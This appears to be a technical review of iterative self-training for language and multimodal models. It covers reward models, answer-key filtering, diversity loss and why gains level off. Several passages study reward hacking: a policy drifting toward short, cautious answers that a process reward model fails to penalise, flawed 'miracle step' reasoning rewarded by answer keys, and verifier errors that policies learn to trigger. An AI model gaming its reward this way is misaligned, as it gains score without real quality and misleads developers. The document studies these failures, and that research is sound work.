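# Reward-model exploitation and diminishing returns in iterative self-training of language and multimodal models

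## How models are trained on their own selected outputs

Iterative self-training is a way to improve a language model, or a multimodal model that also takes images, by training it on its own answers. The model produces several answers to each question in a training set, and a scoring procedure picks out the better ones. Developers train the model on those, then repeat the cycle with the updated model. The method is attractive because worked solutions by human experts are scarce and expensive, while questions with known final answers are fairly plentiful in mathematics and programming, where most of this research takes place.

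These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than from examples to copy. The model being trained is called the policy. An answer's score is its reward, and a separate model trained to give these scores is a reward model. One cycle of sampling, scoring, selecting and training is a round.

The method took shape between 2022 and 2024. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a version called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. Both systems are now outdated, but the loop is widely used. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They treat STaR as a founding work and conclude that self-training works in areas like code and mathematics, where a program can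 check the answer, and degrades elsewhere.

### One question through one round

Consider the question "If 7 − 2x = −3, what is |x|?", whose correct answer is 5. Under the settings Singh and colleagues used for mathematics, the policy generates 32 answers. The answers differ because the policy chooses words with some randomness, the amount of which is set by the "temperature". Suppose 20 answers end in 5 and the other 12 contain a mistake, such as writing 2x = 7 − 3 and reporting 2.

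A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the 12 wrong answers drop out. Of the 20 correct ones, at most 10 go into the training data. Without that cap, solutions to easy questions would outnumber solutions to hard ones, because easy questions yield many correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the policy's weights to make it more likely to produce the kept solutions when given the question. In the next round, the policy might get this question right 26 times in 32.

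A question adds nothing to the training data if the policy fails it all 32 times. Zelikman and colleagues had already found that improvement ends when the policy stops solving new training questions. To get past this, they put the correct answer in the prompt, had the policy generate a justification for it, and trained on the justification with the answer removed from the prompt. When Singh and colleagues tried the same method in early experiments, they got many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

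### Kinds of reward

The simplest reward is an answer key, which requires no learning and consists of a list of correct final answers or, for programs, a set of unit tests. An outcome reward model is trained to give a whole answer one score, an estimate of whether it is correct. A process reward model (PRM) is also trained, but it scores every step of the reasoning. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models by having each choose among 256 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter model. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the outcome model chose correctly 40.4% of the time and the PRM 44.5%. Taking the most common answer gave 39.4%.

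Training a PRM requires a label for every step, and paying people to label steps is costly. Wang and colleagues replaced human labelers with an automatic procedure. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it with rollouts, in which a second model, the completer, finished the solution from that step eight times. The "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach it. In the example, if all eight completions from "2x = 10" arrive at 5, both labels are 1. If only one of eight completions from "2x = 4" reaches 5, the soft label is 1/8 but the hard label is still 1.

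The PRM then learns to predict these labels from the question and the steps so far. An answer's overall score is commonly its lowest step score, since one bad step can invalidate a derivation. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) built their PRM this way in *B-STAR*, a study of how the loop changes during training. They used 15 answers per question and eight completions per step, which produced about 270,000 annotations.

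Such labels are noisy. Suppose a solution reaches −2x = −10, then drops a sign and writes x = −5. Nearly every completion will take the absolute value and report 5, so the procedure labels the incorrect step as good. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) identifies this as a substantial source of error, along with the converse, in which the completer fails to reach the right answer from a correct step. A PRM might still correctly give the step a low score despite its label, because a lost sign ruins the result in most other questions.

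### Why an answer key is not always enough

The solution with the lost sign also passes the answer key, and training on it makes that kind of mistake more likely. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogued six types of faulty reasoning that reach a correct answer in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. One example cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the right result appears after a derivation that does not lead to it, perhaps because the model memorised the answer before this training began.

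Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the problem in a formula. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and ε the small probability that invalid reasoning lands on the correct answer anyway. The expected reward from an answer key is then roughly

α + ε(1 − α).

The second term is reward for unsound work, and training on an answer key reinforces both terms. In a sample of 2,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Anthropic's model Claude judged that 26.28% of the correct ones contained flawed reasoning.

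*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning. In only two did the error undermine the argument for the answer. The other 22 had errors such as slips that the model later corrected or mistakes in side remarks. So even if a quarter of correct answers have some flaw in their reasoning, the share with unsound reasoning could be much smaller.

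In *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal model on its own correct answers and tested it on MathVista, a benchmark of reasoning about images. Training on all correct answers gave 57.2% accuracy. Training on two random correct answers per question gave 55.5%, while training on the two that a process reward model (PRM) scored highest gave 59.2%. The last two runs used the same number of answers per question, so the 3.7-point gap reflects which correct answers the model learned from.

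How the answer key and PRM scores are combined also affects which answers are kept. Liu and colleagues multiply the two scores, so a wrong answer always gets zero. Zeng and colleagues add a key score of 0 or 1 to a PRM score between −1 and 1, and in their main analysis keep answers with a total above zero. As written, that rule keeps a wrong answer whenever its PRM score is positive, and it removes hardly any correct ones. Proofs have no final answer to look up, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes alternating between training a proof verifier and training the proof generator.

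### What carries over from round to round

Every version of the loop samples new answers from the latest policy, or one close to it, but the versions differ in which weights each round of training starts from. STaR and ReST-EM retrain the initial model on each new selection. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is the general name for sampling answers, discarding the bad ones and training on the rest. Iterative RFT continues from the last checkpoint, the weights saved at the end of the previous round. Online RFT also keeps the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, and its schedule of step sizes, so training becomes nearly continuous when rounds are short.

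Zelikman and colleagues restarted training from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, or learning the training questions too specifically. Singh and colleagues found that restarting and continuing from the previous round's model did about equally well on the coding task used for training, but restarting did much better on a different coding test. Zeng and colleagues argue, however, that restarting every round is impractical when the data is large or constantly arriving.

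The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained with an answer key as the only reward. The MathVista figures come from Liu and colleagues, whose "continuous self-evolving" method has the same design as online RFT. The figures for MATH and for APPS, a set of programming problems, come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Starting weights each round | Optimiser | MathVista | MATH | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
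| ReST-EM | initial model | reset | 55.1 | 22.8 | 14.5 |
| Iterative RFT | last checkpoint | reset | 55.7 | 24.2 | 15.2 |
| Online RFT | last checkpoint | inherited | 56.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |

Continuity helps on two of the three. The MATH test had 500 problems, so the scores in that column differ by at most seven questions, which is too small a difference to support a ranking.

### The relation to reinforcement learning

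Policy-gradient reinforcement learning updates the weights to make each sampled answer more probable, in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong answers don't affect the update, and the method reduces to supervised training on the correct ones. The self-training loop is therefore a simple kind of reinforcement learning that draws new samples only once per round.

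*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced both online RFT and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which is now a standard method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 20 of 32 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29, so training also makes wrong answers less likely. In the paper's experiments, online RFT outperformed ordinary RFT late in training, once the policy had moved away from the model that supplied the original samples, and GRPO outperformed both.

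Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with RFT on synthetic counting problems, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The model scored 67.3% before training, 66.9% after one round of RFT, 70.1% after three rounds, and 77.8% with GRPO. The comparison covers only one task and one small model. GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, while RFT did so three times, so the remaining gap combines the benefits of fresher samples and of learning from errors.

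### Exploration, and two senses of exploitation

A round can improve the policy only if the samples include good answers and the scoring identifies them. The first condition depends on what Zeng and colleagues call exploration, the policy's ability to produce correct and varied answers. The usual measure is Pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K samples is correct. Pass@K can be far higher than ordinary accuracy. For example, a policy with a 5% chance of solving a question on each independent try has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries.

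Their second condition is exploitation, meaning how well the reward identifies good answers among the samples. A common measure is best-of-N accuracy, the share of questions for which the reward model's top-ranked answer out of N is correct. Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed Pass@N on the same samples, and the gap between them is the accuracy lost to imperfect ranking. Selecting with an answer key leaves no gap, since it yields a correct answer whenever the samples contain one.

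"Exploiting a reward model" can mean using it to select training data, or it can mean gaming it, where the policy gains score without gaining quality. As an example of selection, if three of the 20 solutions that reach the correct answer to the |x| question lose a sign along the way, a PRM that scores that step low lets the developers train on the other 17. Ye and colleagues tested this kind of selection by discarding the half of the correct answers that their PRM rated lowest, which removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM was only moderately informative.

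In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), the policy exploited the scores of a process reward model (PRM) when they served directly as the reward for problems with images. It drifted towards short, cautious responses that went carefully through the given conditions, which a PRM is unlikely to penalise, and then drew the wrong conclusion. Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to distribution shift. A PRM learns from a fixed collection of answers, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like that collection. Their method uses the PRM only to filter responses. Filtering optimises less strongly for the PRM's scores than using them directly as the reward, but training on the selected responses still makes those the PRM wrongly selected more probable.

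### The levelling-off

Work up to 2024 reported that the loop soon stops producing gains. Zeng and colleagues summarise the earlier results as saturation after three to five rounds. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH rose little after the first round (41% in the second, 41.9% in the third) and that accuracy on APPS fell in the second. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising, so they suspected overfitting. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task, with 50 samples per problem, and found that performance levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

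The number of rounds is only a rough measure of how much training a model received, because rounds vary in length. Zelikman and colleagues ran 16 rounds on arithmetic and 36 on grade-school word problems. On the word problems, the first round had 40 training steps and the thirtieth had 7,912. In Zeng and colleagues' main analysis, every round has 500 steps.

The shrinking gains are puzzling because Singh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both selected answers with an answer key or unit tests, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Either the policy was running short of new correct answers to learn from, or a right-or-wrong signal was too coarse to show which correct answers were worth learning.

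## What has been measured as training proceeds

Accuracy alone can't show which of the two ran short, so several groups recorded other quantities during training. Wu et al. measured how varied the policy's answers were. Zeng et al. and Liu et al. measured this too, along with how well a fixed PRM picked among the answers. Those two studies share an author, Junxian He, and much of their design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

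### Diversity under an answer key

Wu and colleagues tracked the diversity of Mistral-7B's answers across training rounds, using three measures calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers. The first is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words. The second is one minus the average similarity between vectors that represent the answers' meanings. The third, used only for mathematics, is the proportion of equations in the answers that are unique.

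All three measures fell over the rounds without a reward model, for both correct and incorrect answers. This happened with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and with a mixture of the two methods.

The same study looked at what the gains consisted of. After each round, Wu and colleagues listed the test problems that the current model solved and the first-round model did not, with both using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next word). They then gave the first-round model up to 64 random tries at each listed problem, and it solved nearly all of them. Later rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. This evidence is weaker for CommonsenseQA, one of the four tasks, because it is multiple-choice and 64 tries will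 often hit the right option by luck.

Training also affected accuracy on problems unlike the training set. After rounds of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy on the algebra part of MATH dropped under supervised fine-tuning and under the mixture. It rose under DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues suspect that lost diversity is responsible, but ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

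### Nine rounds with a fixed reward model

In their case study, Zeng and colleagues tested adding a PRM to online RFT. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass over the worked solutions in MATH, then ran online RFT from that checkpoint for nine rounds of 500 steps. At the start of each round, the policy generated 32 answers per question at temperature 1.0. One run selected answers using only the answer key, and another used both the key and the PRM, also a 7B Mistral model.

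The PRM stayed fixed throughout. It was trained on answers from the same one-pass checkpoint where self-training began, so in the first round it scored the kind of answers it had been trained on. Any distribution shift could only develop as training continued.

Zeng and colleagues tracked three quantities besides greedy accuracy:

- **Pass@K-S** is the share of questions with at least S different correct answers among K samples. With S = 1 it is ordinary Pass@K, which a single lucky sample can satisfy.
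- **Reward@K-S** is the share of questions for which the S answers that the reward ranks highest are all correct. With S = 1 it is best-of-K accuracy.
- **Diversity** is the proportion of unique equations, the third measure used by Wu and colleagues, calculated on correct answers only.

On the 500 MATH test problems, greedy accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts. Diversity dropped steeply in the run that used only the answer key, but not in the run that used the process reward model (PRM). Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined, while Reward@K-S kept rising. Pass@K ended close to the level of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions.

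The final figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper, where training drew 64 samples per question. All are percentages. Pass@32-4 requires four different correct answers among 32 samples.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH Pass@32 | MATH Pass@32-4 | GSM8K Pass@32 | GSM8K Pass@32-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 | 88.5 | 62.2 |
| Online RFT, key alone | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
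| Online RFT, key and PRM | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 | 91.4 | 76.5 |

With the answer key alone, Pass@32 on MATH ended 3.6 points (18 of 500 problems) below supervised fine-tuning, while Pass@32-4 ended seven points above it. The policy apparently stopped solving some problems it had solved only occasionally, but could now find several solutions to others. The abstract says that exploration "rapidly deteriorates", which describes the diversity curve much better than these final scores.

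Zeng and colleagues suggest that the PRM preserved diversity by favouring well-reasoned solutions, whereas the answer key alone rewards many copies of the same reasoning. Some of the extra variety may also have come from training on wrong answers that their selection rule lets through.

### Did exploitation decline?

The abstract of this paper also reports that the effectiveness of exploiting external rewards "diminishes as well", but the paper's written account of its results does not support this claim. The body of the paper reports that exploitation keeps improving on MATH. Zeng and colleagues think the reason may be that MATH was also the training set. If so, the decline should appear on GSM8K, which supplied no training questions, but the appendix's discussion of GSM8K mentions no decline. It reports only that adding the PRM helped more on GSM8K than on MATH, and Zeng and colleagues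 suggest that MATH problems are too hard for a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge.

Reward@K-S is also hard to interpret because its definition ranks answers by "the reward", which in this run is the sum of the key and PRM scores. If the ranking used that sum, a wrong answer could outrank a correct one only if its PRM score were more than one point higher. Reward@K-S would then mostly measure whether the samples contained S correct answers, and it would count repeats, which Pass@K-S excludes. A policy that kept repeating one correct solution would do well on Reward@K-S and badly on Pass@K-S. This could explain why the two curves moved apart even if the PRM remained equally useful.

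### The multimodal curves

Liu and colleagues monitored MiniCPM-V-2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, as it trained on the two correct answers per question that their PRM ranked highest. After each round, they drew 16 answers to each of 250 validation questions, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Greedy accuracy rose while Pass@K fell at all seven temperatures, though it fell less at the higher ones in the middle and late stages of training.

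Liu and colleagues tracked the PRM's performance during training with Reward-Pass@2, a metric they introduced that gives the share of questions with a correct answer among the two the PRM ranks highest. It is more lenient than Reward@K-S with S = 2, which requires both answers to be correct. Reward-Pass@2 rose early and soon levelled off. They name two possible causes, the policy's reduced exploration and the limits of the reward model itself. They addressed only the first, by adjusting the temperature during training, and left improvements to the PRM for future work.

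Reward-Pass@2 also tests the PRM on a task it does not perform in the training loop, where it ranks only correct answers to find the best-reasoned ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that they know of no reliable way to score the quality of reasoning. A PRM could become much worse at ranking correct answers by their reasoning without any effect on this curve. The validation set is also small, so a drift of a point or two amounts to only a few questions.

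### Why these curves cannot separate the two causes

Suppose researchers sort the validation questions by their 16 samples. Let A be the share of questions with only correct samples, and M the share with a mixture of correct and wrong ones. The rest have no correct sample. Then

Pass@16 = A + M

Reward-Pass@2 = A + rM,

where r is the share of mixed questions for which the PRM places a correct answer in its top two. The PRM affects only r. Everything else depends on the policy.

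Suppose that early in training, all 16 sampled answers are correct on 20% of questions (A), only some are correct on 60% (M), and the PRM succeeds on 80% of these mixed questions (r). Pass@16 is then 80% and Reward-Pass@2 is 68%. Later the policy becomes more consistent, so A rises to 50%, M falls to 25%, and Pass@16 drops to 75%. If the PRM still succeeds on 80% of mixed questions, Reward-Pass@2 is now 70%. If its success rate has fallen to 72%, Reward-Pass@2 is 68% again. Either result would look like a plateau on 250 questions. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found, and they fit a PRM that has kept its skill about as well as one that has lost some.

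The gap between Pass@K and the accuracy of the selected answers equals (1 − r)M, so during training it can shrink because M falls, even if the verifier gets no better at selecting correct answers. In the example, the gap narrows from 12 points to 5 while r stays at 80%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) treats a large gap as a sign that the verifier is missing correct answers, which is reasonable when the policy is fixed.

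Even r does not separate the two causes, because mixed questions differ in how many of their samples are correct. Picking two of 16 answers at random yields at least one correct answer 12.5% of the time if one is correct, 45% if four are, and 77% if eight are. A policy that improves on mixed questions would therefore raise r even if the PRM scored answers at random.

Pass@K is also a flawed measure of exploration. If p is the chance that one sample is correct, Pass@K for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a given K, this depends only on p. A policy whose correct answers all use the same solution gets the same Pass@K as one whose correct answers use ten different solutions, if both succeed equally often.

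If Pass@K drops while average accuracy rises, success has become more uneven across questions. For example, suppose a policy solves each of two questions 30% of the time, so Pass@16 averages 99.7%. If it later solves one 90% of the time and the other 2%, average accuracy rises to 46%, but Pass@16 falls to about 64%.

### Measuring the ranking by itself

A cleaner measure is how often the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one, using only questions that still have both correct and wrong samples. This probability is called the AUC ("area under the curve"). A reward model that scores at random gets 50% however many samples are correct. Results should also be broken down by the number of correct samples, because the questions that remain mixed late in training tend to differ from those mixed at the start. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *When Does Verification Pay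 Off?* (2025) uses the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted, which also describe the verifier separately from the policy.

Best-of-N accuracy can miss large differences in how well verifiers separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares two verifiers for software-engineering agents that are almost equally good at picking the single best attempt, yet their AUCs differ by 0.095. Training uses many of the scores, including those of near misses, so the verifier with the lower AUC would give a noisier signal.

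Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, using the scores of a frozen judge with about 26 billion parameters as the reward. During training, they also recorded whether each of the 25,600 sampled answers matched the key, but did not use this as a training signal. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the judge ranked that answer highest 59.3% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. The judge's average score stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, so there was no sign of gaming.

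Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the run with a judge that used the same underlying model but produced its scores in the usual way. This judge identified the lone correct answer 52.3% of the time. The policies trained with the two judges reached 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH, a difference within the noise. Better ranking helped so little partly because 57% of the groups were entirely correct or entirely wrong, so they contained nothing useful to rank.

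These results show that a frozen judge can remain reliable while a policy improves, but the conditions were favourable. Training was short, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, whereas the policy and PRM in the case study by Zeng and colleagues were the same size. The ranking figures also cover the whole run, so they can't show a trend. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident: its estimated chance of correctness averaged 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. If easy questions drop out of the mixed group as training proceeds, a long run would depend increasingly on problems like these.

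A verifier's AUC can fall because the policy starts making different mistakes. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a GSM8K task in which success required both a correct answer and a particular format, and one part of the verifier checked only the format. At first, 84% of failed answers had the wrong format, and this format check separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.92. After the policy learned the format in training, 96% of the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers, and the AUC fell to 0.51, barely above chance.

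The checker's performance on its own task had hardly changed, and it still ranked successful answers above badly formatted ones 99.5% of the time. Cieślak and Łubiński calculated that even a perfect format checker's score would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

A PRM's ranking accuracy could also fall because the mix of errors changes. Suppose the PRM detects arithmetic slips but misses misread questions. As the policy stops making slips, most of the remaining wrong answers will be misreadings, and ranking accuracy will fall even though the PRM is as accurate on each type of error as before. The PRM is then less useful for the current samples, but the fall doesn't show that it scores unfamiliar answers less accurately. Distinguishing the two explanations requires sorting wrong answers by type of error and comparing the PRM's accuracy on each type over time.

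When there is no answer key, researchers can at least check whether a judge's scores still vary. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) covers virtual try-on, in which an image model shows a person wearing a chosen garment and a judge model marks each output against a list of criteria. The judge marked 11 to 14% of criteria as failed in the first 19 steps. That share fell to 3% when the reward peaked around step 40, which left the judge little basis for telling outputs apart. It rose to 19% by the end.

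### Later measurements of the policy

Newer models show much the same loss of coverage when training continues for many passes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with an answer key, for 20 passes over the questions with eight samples per question. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems stopped rising after the fifth pass, at around 72%, while success on the training questions rose from 68.7% to 77.1%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

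Over the run, the share of training weight on questions that the policy got right at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the training effort was going into questions from which the policy had little left to learn. Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, so a net decline in Pass@K can hide gains on individual problems.

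The narrowing also affects questions that produce no reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with drawing the same number of samples from the untrained model. The trained model eventually solved fewer of the training questions, and its answers were less varied than the untrained model's even on questions it had not yet solved. It had produced no correct answers to those questions for training to reinforce, so the narrowing must have carried over from training on other questions.

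Some output diversity can be lost before self-training starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces two versions of a model through supervised fine-tuning and the stages after it. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one version and 38% in the other, averaged over 15 tasks. In the second version, later reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where an answer key supplied the reward.

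Self-training does not always make a model's outputs less diverse. Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with a form of RFT that keeps only the shortest correct answer out of eight, using three random seeds for each. The number of different final answers per problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with RFT. Part of this difference arises because a less accurate model gives more kinds of wrong answer, but GRPO's correct solutions were also less varied, with a 15% lower share of distinct three-word sequences than RFT's.

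Pass@8 and Pass@32 showed no clear difference between the two methods, as the formula predicts if diversity changes without much effect on rare successes. The RFT result conflicts with those of Wu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, but this version of RFT also left accuracy slightly below that of the starting model. Because diversity rose without an improvement in accuracy, the result provides little evidence about whether a successful loop can avoid losing diversity.

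Gains in accuracy can also shrink while coverage is still growing. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports three successive stages of Qwen3-8B, tested on 5,000 chemical reactions. Single-sample accuracy rose from 28.7% to 38.9% and then 41.6%, so the second gain was about a quarter of the first. Coverage, measured as the share of reactions with at least one correct answer in nine samples (pass@9), rose from 63.8% to 67.4% and then 67.9%. At the last stage, pass@9 was still about 26 percentage points above single-sample accuracy, so the gains had slowed well before the policy ran out of correct answers to select.

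## What determines the gain from one round of selection

The gains from self-training would shrink even with a reliable reward model and a policy that kept all its diversity, because a better policy produces fewer wrong answers for selection to remove. A plateau therefore suggests a bottleneck only if it comes sooner than the falling number of wrong answers would explain.

### The generation-verification gap

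Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how much one round of selection can add. Let f be the policy and g the verifier, which may be a reward model or a language model that judges answers. A rule w turns each of the verifier's scores into a weight, for example 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. J(f) is the average quality of the policy's answers, and J(f[w]) is their average quality after weighting. The generation-verification gap is the difference:

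gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

If 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and 43% of those that pass the filter are correct, the gap is 23 percentage points.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, even with a perfect verifier. The relative gap accounts for this by dividing the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then averaging over questions. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge their own answers to GSM8K, the gap fell from 4.07 points for the 7B model to 3.55 for the 72B model, but the relative gap rose from 14.1% to 21.8%. The larger model made fewer errors, and filtering removed a larger share of them.

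For a round to improve the policy, three conditions must hold. The answers must vary in quality, the verifier must be informative about that quality, and the update must reproduce the selected distribution in the new policy. If the update misses the quality of the selected answers by at most ε, then

J(new policy) − J(old policy) ≥ gap − ε.

The first two conditions fit into one expression. For a single question, where u is an answer's quality and w its weight,

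gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w],

which is the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. The covariance is zero if all the answers are equally good, however sharp the verifier, and also if the weights are unrelated to quality, however varied the answers. A gap near zero could have either cause.

The gap can also be negative. Qwen-1.5 14B answered 63.9% of GSM8K correctly, but keeping only the answers it rated most likely to be "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

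A task that is easy to check can still have a small gap. Checking a four-by-four sudoku is simpler than solving one, yet among the Qwen-2 models only the 72B version had a sizeable gap, of 17.0 points on a starting accuracy of 8.8%. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little here because a model either learned the fact in training or did not. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap in experiments on invented facts, though only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

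When the reward is an answer key, ε can account for much of the loss, although Song and colleagues treat it as usually small. All the selected answers are correct, so the gap is as large as the samples allow. The overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspected would be a loss of this kind, between the selected answers and the policy's performance on new questions. More varied or better-reasoned training answers might reduce that loss, but a gap calculated from final answers does not measure it.

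The policy can also gain more than the gap, as the 7B and 14B Qwen-1.5 models did in their first round because fine-tuning taught them to present the answer in the required format. A model can learn a format only once, so this gain makes the first round look better than later ones.

### A filter with constant error rates

Suppose a filter accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. From 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, it accepts 18 right and 24 wrong, so 43% of the accepted answers are right. Because the filter is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, it triples the ratio of right to wrong answers, from 0.25 to 0.75.

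If the update reproduces this distribution exactly and the filter's error rates stay the same, every further round also triples the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rises from 20% to 43%, 69%, 87% and 95% over four rounds. The gains are 23, 26, 18 and 8 points, so they eventually shrink even though neither the update nor the filter has got worse. The relative gap, which is the gain divided by the error rate before the round, rises from 29% in the first round to 64% in the fourth.

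In general, if the policy's accuracy on a question is p, and the filter accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the policy. It is largest at 50% accuracy and zero at 0% and 100%. The factor a − b depends only on how well the filter separates right answers from wrong ones, and the denominator is the share of all answers that the filter accepts.

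Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar rule for GRPO. In their model, accuracy on a question changes at a speed proportional to

(a − b) p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy eventually reaches 100% if a is greater than b, stays put if they are equal, and falls to zero if b is greater. Within the first case, a noisier verifier only makes learning slower. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems and added artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy rose when a exceeded b and fell when b exceeded a, as predicted.

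With a perfect verifier, the speed of improvement in this model is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. Accuracy on a question that the policy gets right 95% of the time therefore improves about a twelfth as fast as on one it gets right half the time.

### Two ways to reach an early plateau

Suppose the filter weakens, so that its acceptance ratio, a divided by b, falls from 3 in the first round to 2, 1.3 and 1 in the next three. This would happen if it still accepted 90% of right answers while the share of wrong ones it accepted rose from 30% to 45%, 69% and 90%. Accuracy stops rising near 66%, because by the fourth round the filter accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

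If the ratio instead stays at 3 but half the questions have no correct samples, accuracy on the other half must start at 40% for the average to start at 20% again. Accuracy on that half then climbs to 67%, 86%, 95% and 98%, but the average over all questions cannot exceed 50%.

| Average accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant filter | 20 | 43 | 69 | 87 | 95 |
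| Weakening filter | 20 | 43 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Half the questions without correct samples | 20 | 33 | 43 | 47 | 49 |

All three curves flatten, but they can be distinguished by Pass@32 and the filter's AUC. With the weakening filter, Pass@32 stays close to 100%, while the AUC on the current samples falls from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. With the unsolved questions, Pass@32 stays at 50%, and the AUC on questions with both right and wrong samples stays at 80%. With the constant filter, both measures stay high, and the gains shrink only because few errors are left.

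The remedies also differ. Drawing more samples may produce a correct one for a question that has none, which a better filter cannot do, but it does not improve a filter with a ratio of 1.

The 50% ceiling assumes that training on one question never helps with another, but the newly solvable problems that Chen and colleagues found are exceptions. Whether a question has any correct samples also depends partly on how many samples the developers draw.

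### Filters that repeat their mistakes

The constant filter makes its mistakes at random, so a wrong answer that passes in one round has a 30% chance of passing in the next. A trained reward model usually gives an answer the same score every time. Suppose the filter always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the same 10% of right ones. The first round again produces 43% accuracy. Every remaining answer, right or wrong, is of a kind the filter accepts, so the second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 43%. The acceptance ratio has dropped from 3 to 1, although the filter has not changed and the policy has made no new kind of error.

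Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this in knockout tournaments with no training between rounds. A model judged answers in pairs, and the winners advanced to the next round. The accuracy gained per round generally declined, which they attribute to a growing share of surviving answers that benefit from the judge's errors.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow training. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

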